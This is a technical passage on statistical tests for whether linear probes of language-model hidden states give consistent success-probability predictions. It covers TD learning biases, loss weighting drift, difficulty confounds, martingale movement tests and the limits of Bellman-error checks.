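Bootstrapping needs no extra continuations, and its targets are less noisy than final labels, as *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) also argues. In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which predicts whether robots will complete a task, the best TD variant used λ = 0. However, early targets are only as good as the later predictions they copy. This is a serious problem over long texts because, even at λ = 0.95, the final outcome makes up only 0.6 percent of the target 100 tokens before the end. *Le Critique* advises against low λ in reinforcement learning for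 language models because of this bias.

A probe can also overfit to its training problems and then copy the resulting errors back to earlier tokens. *Calibrating World Action Models* avoids this by splitting the data in two, training a predictor on each half, and using each predictor to produce targets for the other half. The final probe trains on all these targets.

### How weighting causes drift

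Suppose half of all responses have 10 steps and succeed 80 percent of the time, while the other half have 40 steps and succeed 40 percent of the time. If nothing in the prompt reveals which kind will follow, the value at the prompt is 0.6. Training with a loss that weights every step equally gives the correct value there, because each response contributes the prompt once.

Many people would instead average the loss within each response first, so that long responses don't dominate. Each step then has a weight of 1/10 in a short response and 1/40 in a long one, and the ideal prediction at the start is

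(0.8/10 + 0.4/40) / (1/10 + 1/40) = 0.72

Once the text shows which kind of response it is, the predictions move to 0.8 or 0.4, which average 0.6. This is an average fall of 0.12, even though the probe has minimised its loss perfectly. Drawing the same number of random tokens from each response has the same effect. Keeping each token with the same probability, or keeping every 200th token, saves storage without causing this fall.

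Weighting every step equally works only if the probe's input indicates how far along the response is. Without this or any other information about the response, the probe would average over all the steps and predict (10 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.4)/50 = 0.48 at every step. Giving the probe the whole history also fixes this, because the number of states gives the position.

Class weights cause a different kind of drift. When most responses are correct, researchers often give failures more weight to balance the two classes. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* does this, and Zhang and colleagues use a similar weight with an extra tuned factor. If 80 percent of responses succeed, full balancing gives each success a quarter of the weight of a failure. The ideal prediction at a prefix with value V is then 0.25V / (0.25V + 1 − V), so a value of 0.8 becomes a prediction of 0.5.

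In the earlier three-branch example, this probe would predict 0.27 before the step. Afterwards it would predict 0.83 for the key step, 0.27 for the neutral step and 0.02 for the error. These average 0.39, so the Bellman error is +0.12, whereas the true value function's is zero. The AUROC stays the same because the weights don't change the order of the predictions. For a consistency test, the simplest solution is to train without class weights. Otherwise, one can convert the predictions to odds and divide by the weight, here 0.25.

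### Squared TD errors penalise real jumps

*The LLM Already Knows* (2025) and Xu and colleagues both define their training loss as the sum of squared TD errors over a response. Xu and colleagues chose TD learning because it enforces consistency from step to step, whereas a probe trained on final rewards can rely on fixed features of the question. This is a good reason to use TD learning for better value estimates, but in a test of whether hidden states yield consistent predictions, training the probe for consistency partly decides the result.

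The effect depends on whether training adjusts both predictions in each TD error or only the current one, a choice that doesn't appear in the formula. *Temporal Difference Learning with Continuous Time and State in the Stochastic Setting* (2022) uses the name "residual gradient method" for adjusting both. Adjusting only the current prediction gives the ordinary TD learning described above.

The residual gradient method has a flaw known as the double-sampling problem. At a given prefix, and without a discount, the average squared TD error has two parts:

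E[δ² | s] = (E[δ | s])² + Var( p(s′) | s )

The expected squared TD error is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared Bellman error, which should be zero. The second is the variance of the next prediction, which should be large wherever the next step matters. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this variance depends on the predictor. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking real jumps in the predicted value.

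In the three-branch example, the true value function has a Bellman error of zero, but its average squared TD error at the branching step is 0.3 × 0.35² + 0.2 × 0.525² = 0.092. To see the effect on a whole response, suppose the chance of success then stays the same until the grader scores the answer.

| Predictor | Before | Key step | Neutral step | Error | Expected sum of squared TD errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
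| True values | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.075 | 0.240 |
| Constant | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| Lowest possible loss | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.6 | 0.338 | 0.194 |

The loss is the same for the true values and a constant prediction, and it is lower for a predictor that makes only half of each jump. The distortion gets worse when there is more text between the branch and the end. If 98 further tokens follow the branch, the loss is lowest when the predictor spreads each change evenly over 100 differences. After the key step, the prediction rises by 0.0035 per token instead of by 0.35 at once. The curve looks smooth, but it misses the jump and drifts predictably afterwards. An explicit penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens has the same effect.

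One remedy is to sample two next tokens independently from the same prefix and multiply their TD errors. The product averages to the squared Bellman error, without the variance term that comes from squaring a single TD error. Sampling twice from the same state is impossible in many real-world systems, as *TD-Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) notes, but it is possible with text. If the data is fixed, a second model can estimate the average next prediction instead, as *Robust Losses for Learning Value Functions* (2022) describes.

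The test measures the Bellman error, which ordinary TD learning pushes towards zero even though it doesn't penalise jumps in value. The main probe should therefore learn from final labels or rollout values, with a TD-trained probe as a comparison. Held-out log loss should determine the settings of both probes.

### Success is partly predictable from the question

Di Cicco trained a linear probe on Qwen3-4B's hidden states at the last token of 444 programming prompts, before the model had written any code. The probe predicted whether the code would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881. Removing the linear effect of prompt length from the hidden states lowered the AUROC to 0.842, and prompt length alone scored 0.657.

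That control doesn't remove the other signs of difficulty in a prompt. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the same benchmark, LiveCodeBench, with two Qwen2.5-Coder models. A classifier based on word frequencies in the prompt scored 0.84 to 0.86, compared with 0.90 to 0.91 for the hidden states.

They also found that longer reasoning makes the outcome harder to predict from the prompt. As GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort on mathematics, its success rate rose from 86.6 to 92.0 percent, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. Linear probes predicted how hard human students found competition problems with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the correlation was only 0.40 to 0.64 for the models' own success rates. A value probe has to predict the model's own success, so controlling only for human difficulty ratings is not enough.

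### Correctness and position during reasoning

Zhang and colleagues probed six reasoning models at the points where they stated an intermediate answer, to predict whether that answer was correct. When training and test problems came from the same dataset, the probes generally had an AUROC above 0.7, and the best, on competition problems with a 32-billion-parameter model, exceeded 0.9. Calibration errors were mostly below 0.1. For one model, probes also predicted whether the next intermediate answer would be correct before the model stated it. Their accuracy peaked at 79 percent near the answer and was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the text leading up to it.

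Those predictions estimate whether the next intermediate answer will be correct, and the model may later revise that answer, so they are not values in the sense needed here. When a correct answer follows a wrong one, the target changes from 0 to 1 even if success was likely all along. A probe trained this way can therefore fail the Bellman relation for the final outcome.

The main probe of Subhnil and colleagues predicts the final outcome with an AUROC of 0.81. A classifier that used eleven features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked, scored 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B model. The probe's lead was statistically clear but smaller than 0.05, the minimum the researchers had set in advance as evidence that the probe captured information beyond the text features. After they removed the effects of response length, difficulty, problem source and answer format from the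 probe's scores, its AUROC fell to 0.73 on the 4B model and 0.72 on the 8B model.

Hidden states also contain information about a token's position in the response. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025) trained linear probes to predict which tenth of a response a token came from. The best probe was right 35.9 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing, but only 21.2 percent of the time on responses longer than those in training. They caution that the probes may be reading token position and expected length rather than progress on the problem.

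A probe can legitimately use position, since the number of tokens so far is part of the prefix, but not final length, which the prefix doesn't contain. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) tested a published predictor for software agents at 25 percent of each run, a point that depends on the final length. Its AUROC was 0.63 there and 0.57 when they instead stopped each run after a fixed number of turns.

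### Separating difficulty from the course of one attempt

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example of how task difficulty inflates AUROC. An agent attempts two tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within each task.

Bulut writes this as a formula. If a share m of the success–failure pairs come from the same problem, then

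pooled AUROC = m · (AUROC within problems) + (1 − m) · (AUROC between problems)

With one response per problem, m is zero, and the score can't show whether a probe's predictions contain information about a particular attempt. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* uses this design, with greedy decoding. To measure how much problem difficulty could explain, Bulut predicted the outcome of each of 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 responses from other attempts at the same problem. This predictor had an AUROC of 0.873 without using the response itself.

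Bulut then built a similar early probe using data with 256 responses per problem. At token 4, its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems, and the within-problem score stayed near chance up to token 512. A new probe trained after subtracting each problem's average hidden state did slightly better, reaching 0.556 at token 32. Most of the remaining signal came from three of the 22 problems.

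After four tokens, different attempts at a problem usually have nearly the same value, so even the true value function would score close to 0.5 within problems. The result at token 4 is therefore not evidence of a bad probe. A value probe should do better later, once the attempts have diverged.

Agents show a similar pattern. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues probed two models' hidden states during their first ten turns on software tasks. The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. For the second model, the study could detect only an AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, so a weak signal remains possible. In another dataset, the AUROC of a predictor based on the agents' visible behaviour rose from 0.517 after two turns to 0.653 after twenty, though the set of runs still in progress also changed.

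Even a probe that scores well at comparing responses to the same problem needs to be checked against a baseline that reads only the text. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe ranked a correct response above an incorrect one to the same question in 74 percent of 73 pairs. A classifier that read only the words of the same 48 tokens scored 75 percent. In a larger set of pairs, the probe scored 76 percent when the incorrect response stated its answer first, but 52 percent otherwise, which is close to chance. The probe may have mostly detected that a response was committing to an answer too early.

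### Baselines for the consistency test

Each baseline should produce a prediction at every token, so that it can go through the same tests as the probe.

| Baseline | How to build it | Expected behaviour along a response |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | success rate of other responses to the same problem | constant until the outcome |
| Length so far | success rate of responses still unfinished at this token | changes steadily, whatever the text contains |
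| Text features | classifier on the words written so far | can jump when an answer or a correction appears |
| Next-token entropy | classifier on the model's uncertainty about the next token | varies from token to token |
| Shuffled labels | same probe, with outcomes shuffled among responses to each problem | reflects difficulty but not the particular attempt |

How the labels are shuffled determines what the last baseline controls for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles them among all states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at that position but removes any link to the question. Probes trained on the real labels beat these controls by an average of 0.28 AUROC on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model, but they may have done so by detecting which questions are easy. Shuffling within each question preserves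 that question's success rate, so a probe can beat this control only by learning something about the individual attempt.

Some of these baselines can pass a test that checks whether the average change is zero. In the example with short and long responses, a predictor that counts steps and ignores the text outputs 0.6 until step 10. Half of the responses then end, with an average reward of 0.8, and the prediction for the rest falls to 0.4, so the average change is zero.

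## Testing whether predicted changes average to zero

The true value function has an average TD error of zero at every prefix, whatever the text before it contains. So for any quantity f(s) that we can compute from the prefix s,

E[ f(s) · δ ] = 0

where δ is the TD error of the next step. Most of the tests below are choices of f. Economists use the same identity to check whether people revise their forecasts rationally, and much of the statistical advice here comes from Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. The one-step check needs access to the language model. The other tests need only the probe's predictions along sampled answers, a few logged quantities and the final outcomes.

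### The one-step check

In most forecasting problems nobody knows the exact probability of each possible next event. A language model computes it for every token, so we can calculate the Bellman error at a prefix directly:

B(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · V̂(sa) − V̂(s)

If token a ends the answer, the reward replaces V̂(sa). The null hypothesis is that B(s) = 0 at every prefix. The check requires running the model because the probe must read the hidden states after tokens the model could have written but didn't.

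The vocabulary has too many tokens to try them all, but a few usually have nearly all the probability. Suppose the 20 most likely tokens have 99 percent of it. The predictions after the other tokens lie between 0 and 1, so counting them as 0 makes B(s) too low by at most 0.01. Top-p sampling gives the unlikely tokens zero probability, so the calculation can be exact. Trying 20 candidates takes 20 single-token passes through the model, whereas sampling 128 continuations of 1,000 tokens takes 128,000 passes.

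Using the known probabilities also removes sampling noise. In the three-branch example, the true value function's TD errors have a standard deviation of 0.30, so estimating their average with a standard error of 0.01 would take about 920 sampled steps. If each branch were a single token, computing the exact average would take three predictions.

A cruder check needs no extra passes. If a token has probability q, writing it can't change the value by more than 1 − q, because the other tokens, which must balance the change, have a total probability of only 1 − q. If a prediction changes by 0.2 after a token with probability 0.95, it violates the Bellman relation, whatever the probe would have predicted after other tokens. It makes sense to scan the stored answers for such changes first.

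Both versions need the probabilities the model sampled from, after temperature and truncation. *Autoregressive Decoding as a Martingale* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any token, the number of times the model writes it minus the sum of its probabilities at each position averages to zero, even when answers vary in length. The same argument works for whichever token is likeliest at each position, so we can check the logged probabilities by adding them up for these tokens and comparing the total with how often the model wrote them. If the log contains probabilities at temperature 1 but the model sampled at 0.6, the model will have written the likeliest token more often than those probabilities predict.

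A probe that misses mistakes has positive Bellman errors just before steps where mistakes are likely, like the +0.105 in the three-branch example. Slow drift is harder to see one token at a time, because an average Bellman error of 0.0002 looks negligible but adds up to 0.2 over 1,000 tokens. One way to look for it is to sample 100 continuations of 200 tokens from a prefix, average the predictions at their ends, and compare the result with the prediction at the prefix. A continuation that finishes early contributes its reward instead.

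### Regressing the next change on what the prefix contains

With stored answers alone, we can regress the TD error on quantities available at the prefix:

δ = β₀ + β₁ · (current prediction) + β₂ · (last change) + β₃ · (position) + β₄ · (entropy) + error

Position is the number of tokens so far, and entropy measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. If we first subtract each quantity's mean, β₀ is the average drift. Under the null hypothesis, all five coefficients are zero.

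| Coefficient | Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Average drift | positive | the first predictions are too low, or training used a discount |
| Current prediction | negative | noise, or overreaction to the text |
| Current prediction | positive | underreaction, so that high predictions keep rising and low ones keep falling |
| Last change | negative | jitter from token to token |
| Last change | positive | smoothing, which spreads one jump over several tokens |
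| Position | either | loss weights that depend on the answer's length |
| Entropy | either | a poor response to tokens at which the model is unsure |

Regressing the change in rollout values on the current value gives a negative slope from sampling noise alone. A negative slope is a real failure for a frozen probe, because the probe gives the same prediction each time it reads a prefix. If its high predictions tend to be too high, anyone who sees one can expect the next to be lower.

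Ordinary standard errors assume that all changes have the same variance, but predictions near 0 or 1 usually move less than those near 0.5. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated 100 sequences of perfectly rational forecasts, an ordinary test for correlation between successive changes rejected them 67 percent of the time instead of the expected 5 percent. Standard errors that allow for unequal variance lowered the rate to about 5 percent.

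Regressions on the predictions' own history can miss predictable changes. Suppose the probe in the three-branch example reacts one token late, so it stays at 0.6 on all three branches and then moves to 0.95, 0.6 or 0.075. The next change is certain to be +0.35 after a key step and −0.525 after an error. But the current prediction, the last change and the position are the same on all three branches, and the changes average to zero across them, so the regression doesn't detect the delay. The one-step check detects it at any prefix just after a key step or an error.

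A regression can also find the delay if it includes a variable that distinguishes the branches, such as the hidden state. The most general version trains a second model on half of the problems to predict the TD error δ from the hidden states, then multiplies each of that model's predictions on the other half by the actual δ. If the products average more than zero, the changes were predictable.

### Earlier martingale tests on language models

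*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) used the slope on the current belief to study how language models' beliefs change during reasoning. Six models reasoned step by step about questions drawn from forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views, and decisions on whether to accept conference papers. Each model was tested under three conditions: no system prompt, a prompt to doubt its first opinion, and a prompt to argue only for that opinion. A separate model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the probability of a "yes" answer after each step. The Martingale Score is the slope from regressing the change in this probability on its value before the change.

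The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, source and prompt. It averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on the Reddit questions. With a slope of 0.103, a belief of 0.8 rises by about 0.02 more at the next step than a belief of 0.6. He et al. call this pattern belief entrenchment. On the forecasting questions, probabilities tended to be less accurate when scores were further from zero.

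Independent errors by the judging model can't explain the positive slopes, since such errors would push them down. However, each prompt contained all the steps of an answer, so the judging model's scores for early steps could reflect what came later.

The study tested beliefs that models expressed in text, as interpreted by another model, rather than probes. The null hypothesis also differs, because values satisfy the Bellman relation by definition, while a belief about an election satisfies it only if the reasoning is rational. A failure in the study therefore counts against the language model, whereas a failure in a probe test counts against the probe. The study's score also leaves out average drift, so a belief that rose by 0.05 at every step regardless of its level would score zero.

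Researchers had already used martingale tests to study in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave models such as Llama 2, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5 the results of 50 coin flips and had them continue the sequence. The flips a model generates contain no new information about the coin, so its predictions should not drift on average as it adds them. Most models passed the test when they generated 25 more flips, but violations were more common with 100. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning. In preliminary experiments with OLMo-3.1-32B on mathematics and science questions, it found a temporary violation in the first few steps.

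Falck and colleagues computed the same statistics on data simulated from a correct Bayesian model to decide how large a deviation must be to count as a violation. A similar check is useful for probes, because running the test code on artificial answers with known values, such as repeated draws from the three-branch example, shows how often the test rejects a correct value function.

### Movement and the fall in uncertainty

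Augenblick and Rabin's main test compares how much predictions move with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of squared changes in the prediction. Uncertainty is p(1 − p) for a prediction p, which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero when the outcome is certain. If the predictions satisfy the Bellman relation, the expected movement over any stretch equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

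The proof takes one line of algebra. If a prediction goes from p to p′, then

(p′ − p)² − [ p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′) ] = (2p − 1)(p − p′)

The left side is the movement minus the fall in uncertainty. On the right, 2p − 1 is fixed given the prefix and p − p′ averages to zero, so their product averages to zero. Summing over the steps gives the same result for a whole answer. Uncertainty is zero once the grader has scored the answer, so the expected total movement is p₀(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the first prediction.

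Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two coin tosses and the probability that both come up heads, which starts at 0.25.

| Tosses | Predictions | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 0.25, 0, 0 | 1/16 |

The average movement is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75. No individual sequence has exactly this movement, so the test has to average over many answers. In the three-branch example, the expected movement at the branching step is 0.092. The uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 0.24 to an average of 0.148.

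To run the test, calculate the movement minus the fall in uncertainty for each of the n steps, including the last one to the outcome. The test statistic is

Z = √n · (average difference) / (standard deviation of the differences)

Under the null hypothesis, Z is approximately standard normal. Augenblick and Rabin also report the average movement divided by the average fall in uncertainty. A ratio of 1.2 means 20 percent more movement than expected. Ratios above 1 suggest noise or overreaction, and ratios below 1 suggest underreaction.

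They applied the test to three kinds of forecast. The ratio was 1.20 for people predicting geopolitical events, 1.05 for prices on a sports betting market, and 0.93 for an algorithm that estimates a baseball team's chance of winning from the current state of the game.

They suggest that the algorithm may get this result because its predictions don't account for how the game reached its current state. Suppose teams leading 2–0 always win, while teams leading 2–1 win 75 percent of the time on average. When a team's lead goes from 2–0 to 2–1, its predicted chance of winning drops from 100 to 75 percent, even though it is still certain to win. Each prediction is calibrated for the current score, but the sequence violates the martingale property. A probe that reads only the current hidden state can fail in the same way.

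### Which faults each test detects

Augenblick and Rabin use simulations to compare the tests on 100 sequences of forecasts with known faults. The table shows how often each test rejected the forecasts at the 5 percent level.

| Fault in the forecasts | Movement test | Regression on last change | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Underreacts to new evidence | 63% | 14% | 8% |
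| Overreacts to new evidence | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Partly forgets earlier evidence | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Overweights its earlier belief | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 0.6 instead of 0.5 | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The movement test detected faulty updating best but missed the wrong starting point, which the drift test caught about half the time. The movement test gives no weight to changes that start from 0.5, because 2p − 1 is zero there. If a probe always went from 0.5 to 0.75, the test would not detect that step. Faults can also cancel. The betting prices moved too much early in games and too little late in games, so the overall ratio was close to 1. Calculating the ratio separately for early and late tokens avoids this cancellation.

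Counting observations is a poor way to judge whether a sample is large enough. Suppose an answer starts at value 0.5 and each of its 1,000 tokens has the same small chance of ruining it. If no mistake occurs, the true value rises gradually to 1, and all 1,000 changes are positive. A test that treated these changes as independent observations would reject the true value function with great confidence. But the sum of their squares is only about 0.0003, because the large drops occur in other answers.

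Augenblick and Rabin therefore recommend using the normal approximation only when the total movement across all sequences is at least 3. For complete answers, the sum of the starting uncertainties can replace total movement. Reaching 3 takes 12 answers that start at 0.5, or 64 that start at 0.95. These are minimums for a valid test, and detecting moderate faults takes more answers. Even with 100 sequences, the movement test missed over a third of the cases of underreaction and overreaction in the table.

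A single answer can be enough to reject consistency if its predictions move a lot. Movement can't be negative and should average 0.25 for an answer that starts at 0.5, so it can exceed 5 at most 5 percent of the time. Augenblick and Rabin prove that this cutoff can be lowered to about 2.07, and their numerical work suggests that 1.31 would be enough. No such test exists for too little movement, because even the true value function can produce an answer like the one whose predictions creep up from 0.5 to 1.

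### Noise, coarser steps and smoothing

Suppose a probe's predictions equal the true values plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, which would hardly be visible on a plot. Each change contains the noise of two predictions, so it adds twice the noise variance, or 0.0008, to the expected movement. Over 1,000 tokens the noise adds 0.8, while the starting uncertainty is at most 0.25. The probe therefore fails the movement test badly even though every prediction is close to the truth.

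In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, noise of a similar size changed the ratio by only a percent or two, because each sequence had about 20 steps. Measuring the probe's predictions less often also reduces the effect of noise, because the movement due to noise grows with the number of steps, while the true values' expected movement over a whole answer doesn't depend on it.

| Tokens between measurements | Changes in 1,000 tokens | Movement added by noise | Movement ratio, starting at 0.5 |
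|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.08 | 1.32 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.016 | 1.06 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.004 | 1.02 |

Reporting the ratio at several step lengths helps identify the source of excess movement. If the excess is proportional to the number of changes, it probably comes from independent noise. If it stays the same regardless of the number of changes, the cause is more persistent, such as overreaction that lasts for hundreds of tokens.

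Coarser steps also hide any error that corrects itself between measurements. If the prediction falls from 0.6 to 0.2 at a harmless "wait" and recovers 30 tokens later, measurements taken 50 tokens apart may miss the drop. A probe that passes only with 50-token steps is consistent at that scale, but its token-by-token changes are unreliable.

Smoothing also removes the noise, but it distorts real jumps. Averaging the last 50 predictions cuts the movement due to noise from 0.8 to about 0.0003. It also spreads a real jump of 0.35 over 50 rises of 0.007, which cuts the movement due to the jump from 0.12 to 0.0025. The smoothed predictions then move too little, and one rise can be used to predict another. A tester who smooths the predictions should treat the smoothed probe as a new probe and rerun every test on it.

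A probe's fluctuations are part of its output, and anyone who uses its changes to assign credit to tokens uses the fluctuations too. This is a reason not to subtract their effect as measurement error, although we would do so for rollout values. Augenblick and Rabin similarly argue that if a person's beliefs really do swing at random, the test should detect it.

### The last step

Predictions can form a perfect martingale and have nothing to do with the outcome. The link comes from the last step, where the reward Y replaces the next prediction. The null hypothesis is that

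E[ Y − p | p ] = 0

where p is the last prediction before the answer ends. In other words, the last predictions should be calibrated, including within groups defined by anything else in the prefix, such as the length or the format of the answer.

The last step needs its own test because averaging over all steps can hide its error. If the last prediction is too high by 0.1, the average TD error of a 1,000-token answer changes by only 0.0001. Confidence also doesn't necessarily become more reliable near the end. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measured confidence using the probabilities of the generated tokens, and the calibration error rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. Token probabilities are not value predictions, but this result is another reason to check the end of the answer separately.

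At the last step, it makes sense to average the Bellman error over many answers instead of testing one prefix at a time. Once the model has written its final answer, the true value is 0 or 1, so a probe that outputs 0.8 has an error of +0.2 or −0.8. To avoid any error, the probe would have to output exactly 1 for every correct answer and 0 for every incorrect one. Averaging tests the weaker requirement that the probe's outputs match how often the answers are correct.

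Answers that hit the length limit without finishing have to stay in the data, with a reward of 0. If 60 percent of all answers are correct and 10 percent hit the limit, 67 percent of the finished ones are correct. A tester who dropped the unfinished answers would wrongly conclude that a prediction of 0.6 was too low.

### How often a correct answer can look lost

A correct answer may have passed through a prefix from which success was unlikely, but this can't happen often. Suppose answers start at value v, and let c be a lower threshold. Once an answer's value has fallen to c or below, its chance of success is at most c. The probability that an answer falls that far and still succeeds is therefore at most c. Since a share v of all answers succeed,

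share of correct answers that ever fall to c ≤ c / v

For v = 0.6 and c = 0.1, the limit is 17 percent. A tighter limit takes into account that only some answers can fall to c. The average value must stay at v even if every other answer ends at 1, so at most a share (1 − v)/(1 − c) can fall that far. Multiplying by this share gives

share of correct answers that ever fall to c ≤ c(1 − v) / ((1 − c)v)

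which is 7.4 percent in the example.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) proves the tighter bound for a safety filter. The filter blocks any token that would lower the chance of a safe response below a threshold, and the bound limits how many responses the filter alters that would have been safe without it. The researchers note that the guarantee may fail when a probe estimates the values, so they choose the threshold using held-out safe responses instead.

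To test consistency, we can count how often the bound fails. Suppose 300 correct answers had a first prediction of about 0.6 and came from a group in which about 60 percent of answers were correct. At most 22 of the 300 should ever have had a prediction of 0.1 or lower, give or take about 5 for chance. If 60 of them did, the probe's predictions drop too readily.

By the same argument, if a probe is consistent, its value can reach 0.95 on at most 7.9 percent of the wrong answers where it starts at 0.6. A higher share means the probe becomes confident too early.

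These counts depend on the most extreme prediction in each answer, so they are sensitive to noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, the largest downward error in 1,000 independent predictions is typically about 0.065. An answer whose true value stays near 0.16 for a long time could easily appear to fall to 0.1. Conversely, a probe can satisfy the bound simply because its predictions hardly change.

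### Sorting answers by outcome

The easiest mistake to make with these tests is to treat it as a failure when the average predictions for correct and incorrect answers drift apart. The true values do the same once we sort them by outcome, and we can calculate by how much. Let v be the value at a prefix and V′ the value one step later. A branch contributes to the correct answers in proportion to its value, so the average next value among them is E[V′²]/v. Since E[V′²] equals v² plus the variance of V′,

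average next value among correct answers = v + Var(V′)/v

average next value among incorrect answers = v − Var(V′)/(1 − v)

In the three-branch example, the variance of 0.092 gives the averages of 0.75 and 0.37 mentioned earlier. The rise and the fall cancel when each is weighted by the size of its group. Larger jumps make the curves separate faster.

A similar problem arises when researchers track a model's confidence in the answer it eventually gives. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) measures this after each reasoning step. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) does so for a vision-language model and finds that confidence grows at a similar rate for correct and incorrect answers. Neither paper presents its curves as a martingale test, and they can't serve as one. If a model is equally likely to settle on A or B, each option's probability starts at 0.5 and has no drift. But the probability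 of whichever option the model finally chooses rises from 0.5 to 1 every time.

The remedy is to sort answers by something known at the prefix, such as the first prediction or the success rate of other attempts at the problem. Answers that have ended must also stay in the average, counted at their reward of 0 or 1. Otherwise the average drifts when easier answers finish first, as in the earlier example with 10-step and 40-step answers.

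### Standard errors and repeated tests

The TD errors of the true value function are uncorrelated, even within one answer, but those of a real probe are correlated. Suppose the probe initially predicts a 0.7 chance of success on a problem that the policy solves only half the time. The TD errors in each answer to that problem then sum to −0.2 on average, so ten answers provide much of the same information. Standard errors should therefore be computed with the problem as the unit, for example by resampling whole problems with all their answers.

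With 16 answers to each of 100 problems and a correlation of 0.2 between answers to the same problem, the variance of the average is four times what it would be if all 1,600 answers were independent. The standard error therefore doubles, as if there were only 400 independent answers. Augenblick and Rabin grouped their data on human forecasters by both person and event, since one piece of news can change many people's predictions at once.

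Trying many layers, step lengths and regressors produces false alarms. If a tester runs 100 tests at the 5 percent level on a consistent predictor, about five will reject it. The tester can limit these false alarms by choosing a few main tests in advance, such as the average drift, the slope on the current prediction, the movement ratio at two step lengths and the last step. With five tests, requiring a p-value below 0.01 for each keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5 percent. The tester should retest patterns found in a wider search on new problems.

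With millions of tokens, even a trivial deviation becomes statistically significant. The betting market's ratio of 1.05, calculated from 7.4 million prices, had a Z of almost 20, but Augenblick and Rabin describe the prices as reasonably close to satisfying the relationship. A probe's results should therefore include the drift over a whole answer and the movement ratio, both with confidence intervals, alongside any p-values. For the drift, a tester can set a tolerance in advance, such as two percentage points per answer, and check that the whole confidence interval lies within it.

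## What passing or failing a consistency test shows

A consistency test compares a probe's predictions with each other and with the final outcomes, but not with the true values of individual prefixes. A probe can therefore pass while being wrong about most prefixes, or fail while being close to the true values, for example when small independent noise affects every prediction.

### How value errors cancel

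Let e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) be the value error at a prefix, which is positive when the prediction is too high. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the Bellman error depends only on these value errors, because the true values satisfy the Bellman relation and drop out. Without a discount, the Bellman error is

B(s) = E[ e(s′) ] − e(s)

Two equally inaccurate probes can get very different results on a consistency test. Suppose one probe's predictions are too high by 0.2 at every prefix. The errors in consecutive predictions cancel, so the Bellman error is zero until the last step, where the reward replaces the next prediction and the error is −0.2. This probe looks almost perfectly consistent. Suppose another probe is also off by 0.2 at every prefix, but randomly too high or too low. Its Bellman error has an average size of 0.2 at every step.

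Adding up the formula from a prefix to the end of the answer shows that the prediction at that prefix is too high by exactly the total amount it is expected to fall between there and the outcome. So if the Bellman error is zero at every prefix the policy can reach, including finished answers, the predictions equal the true values. In practice, testers average over many different prefixes, and errors with opposite signs can cancel.

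A small Bellman error is also compatible with a wide range of value errors. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, with a discount of 0.99, the average value error can be anywhere from about half to 100 times the average size of the Bellman error. Without a discount, the upper limit grows with the length of the answer.

Leaving out steps removes even this limit. In the simplest example from the same paper, the reward is always zero and the data contain a single step from one state to another. Without a discount, assigning 100 to both states satisfies the Bellman relation on that step, although both true values are 0. In text, the easiest step to leave out is the last one. If the test omits it, a probe that outputs 0.9 for every prefix of every answer passes perfectly.

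### The lowest Bellman error did not mean the lowest value error

Fujimoto and colleagues tested whether lower Bellman error means more accurate value predictions on five simulated robot tasks. They trained networks to predict the rewards of a fixed expert policy, using a million steps generated by that policy. One method minimised squared TD errors by adjusting both predictions in each error. A second, fitted Q-evaluation, adjusted only the current prediction, and a third learned from the total rewards that followed. The first method generally had the lowest Bellman error but typically the highest value error. On the humanoid task, the mean squared Bellman error was 1.11 for the first method and 45.58 for fitted Q-evaluation, but their value errors were 6 percent and 2 percent of the average true value, respectively.

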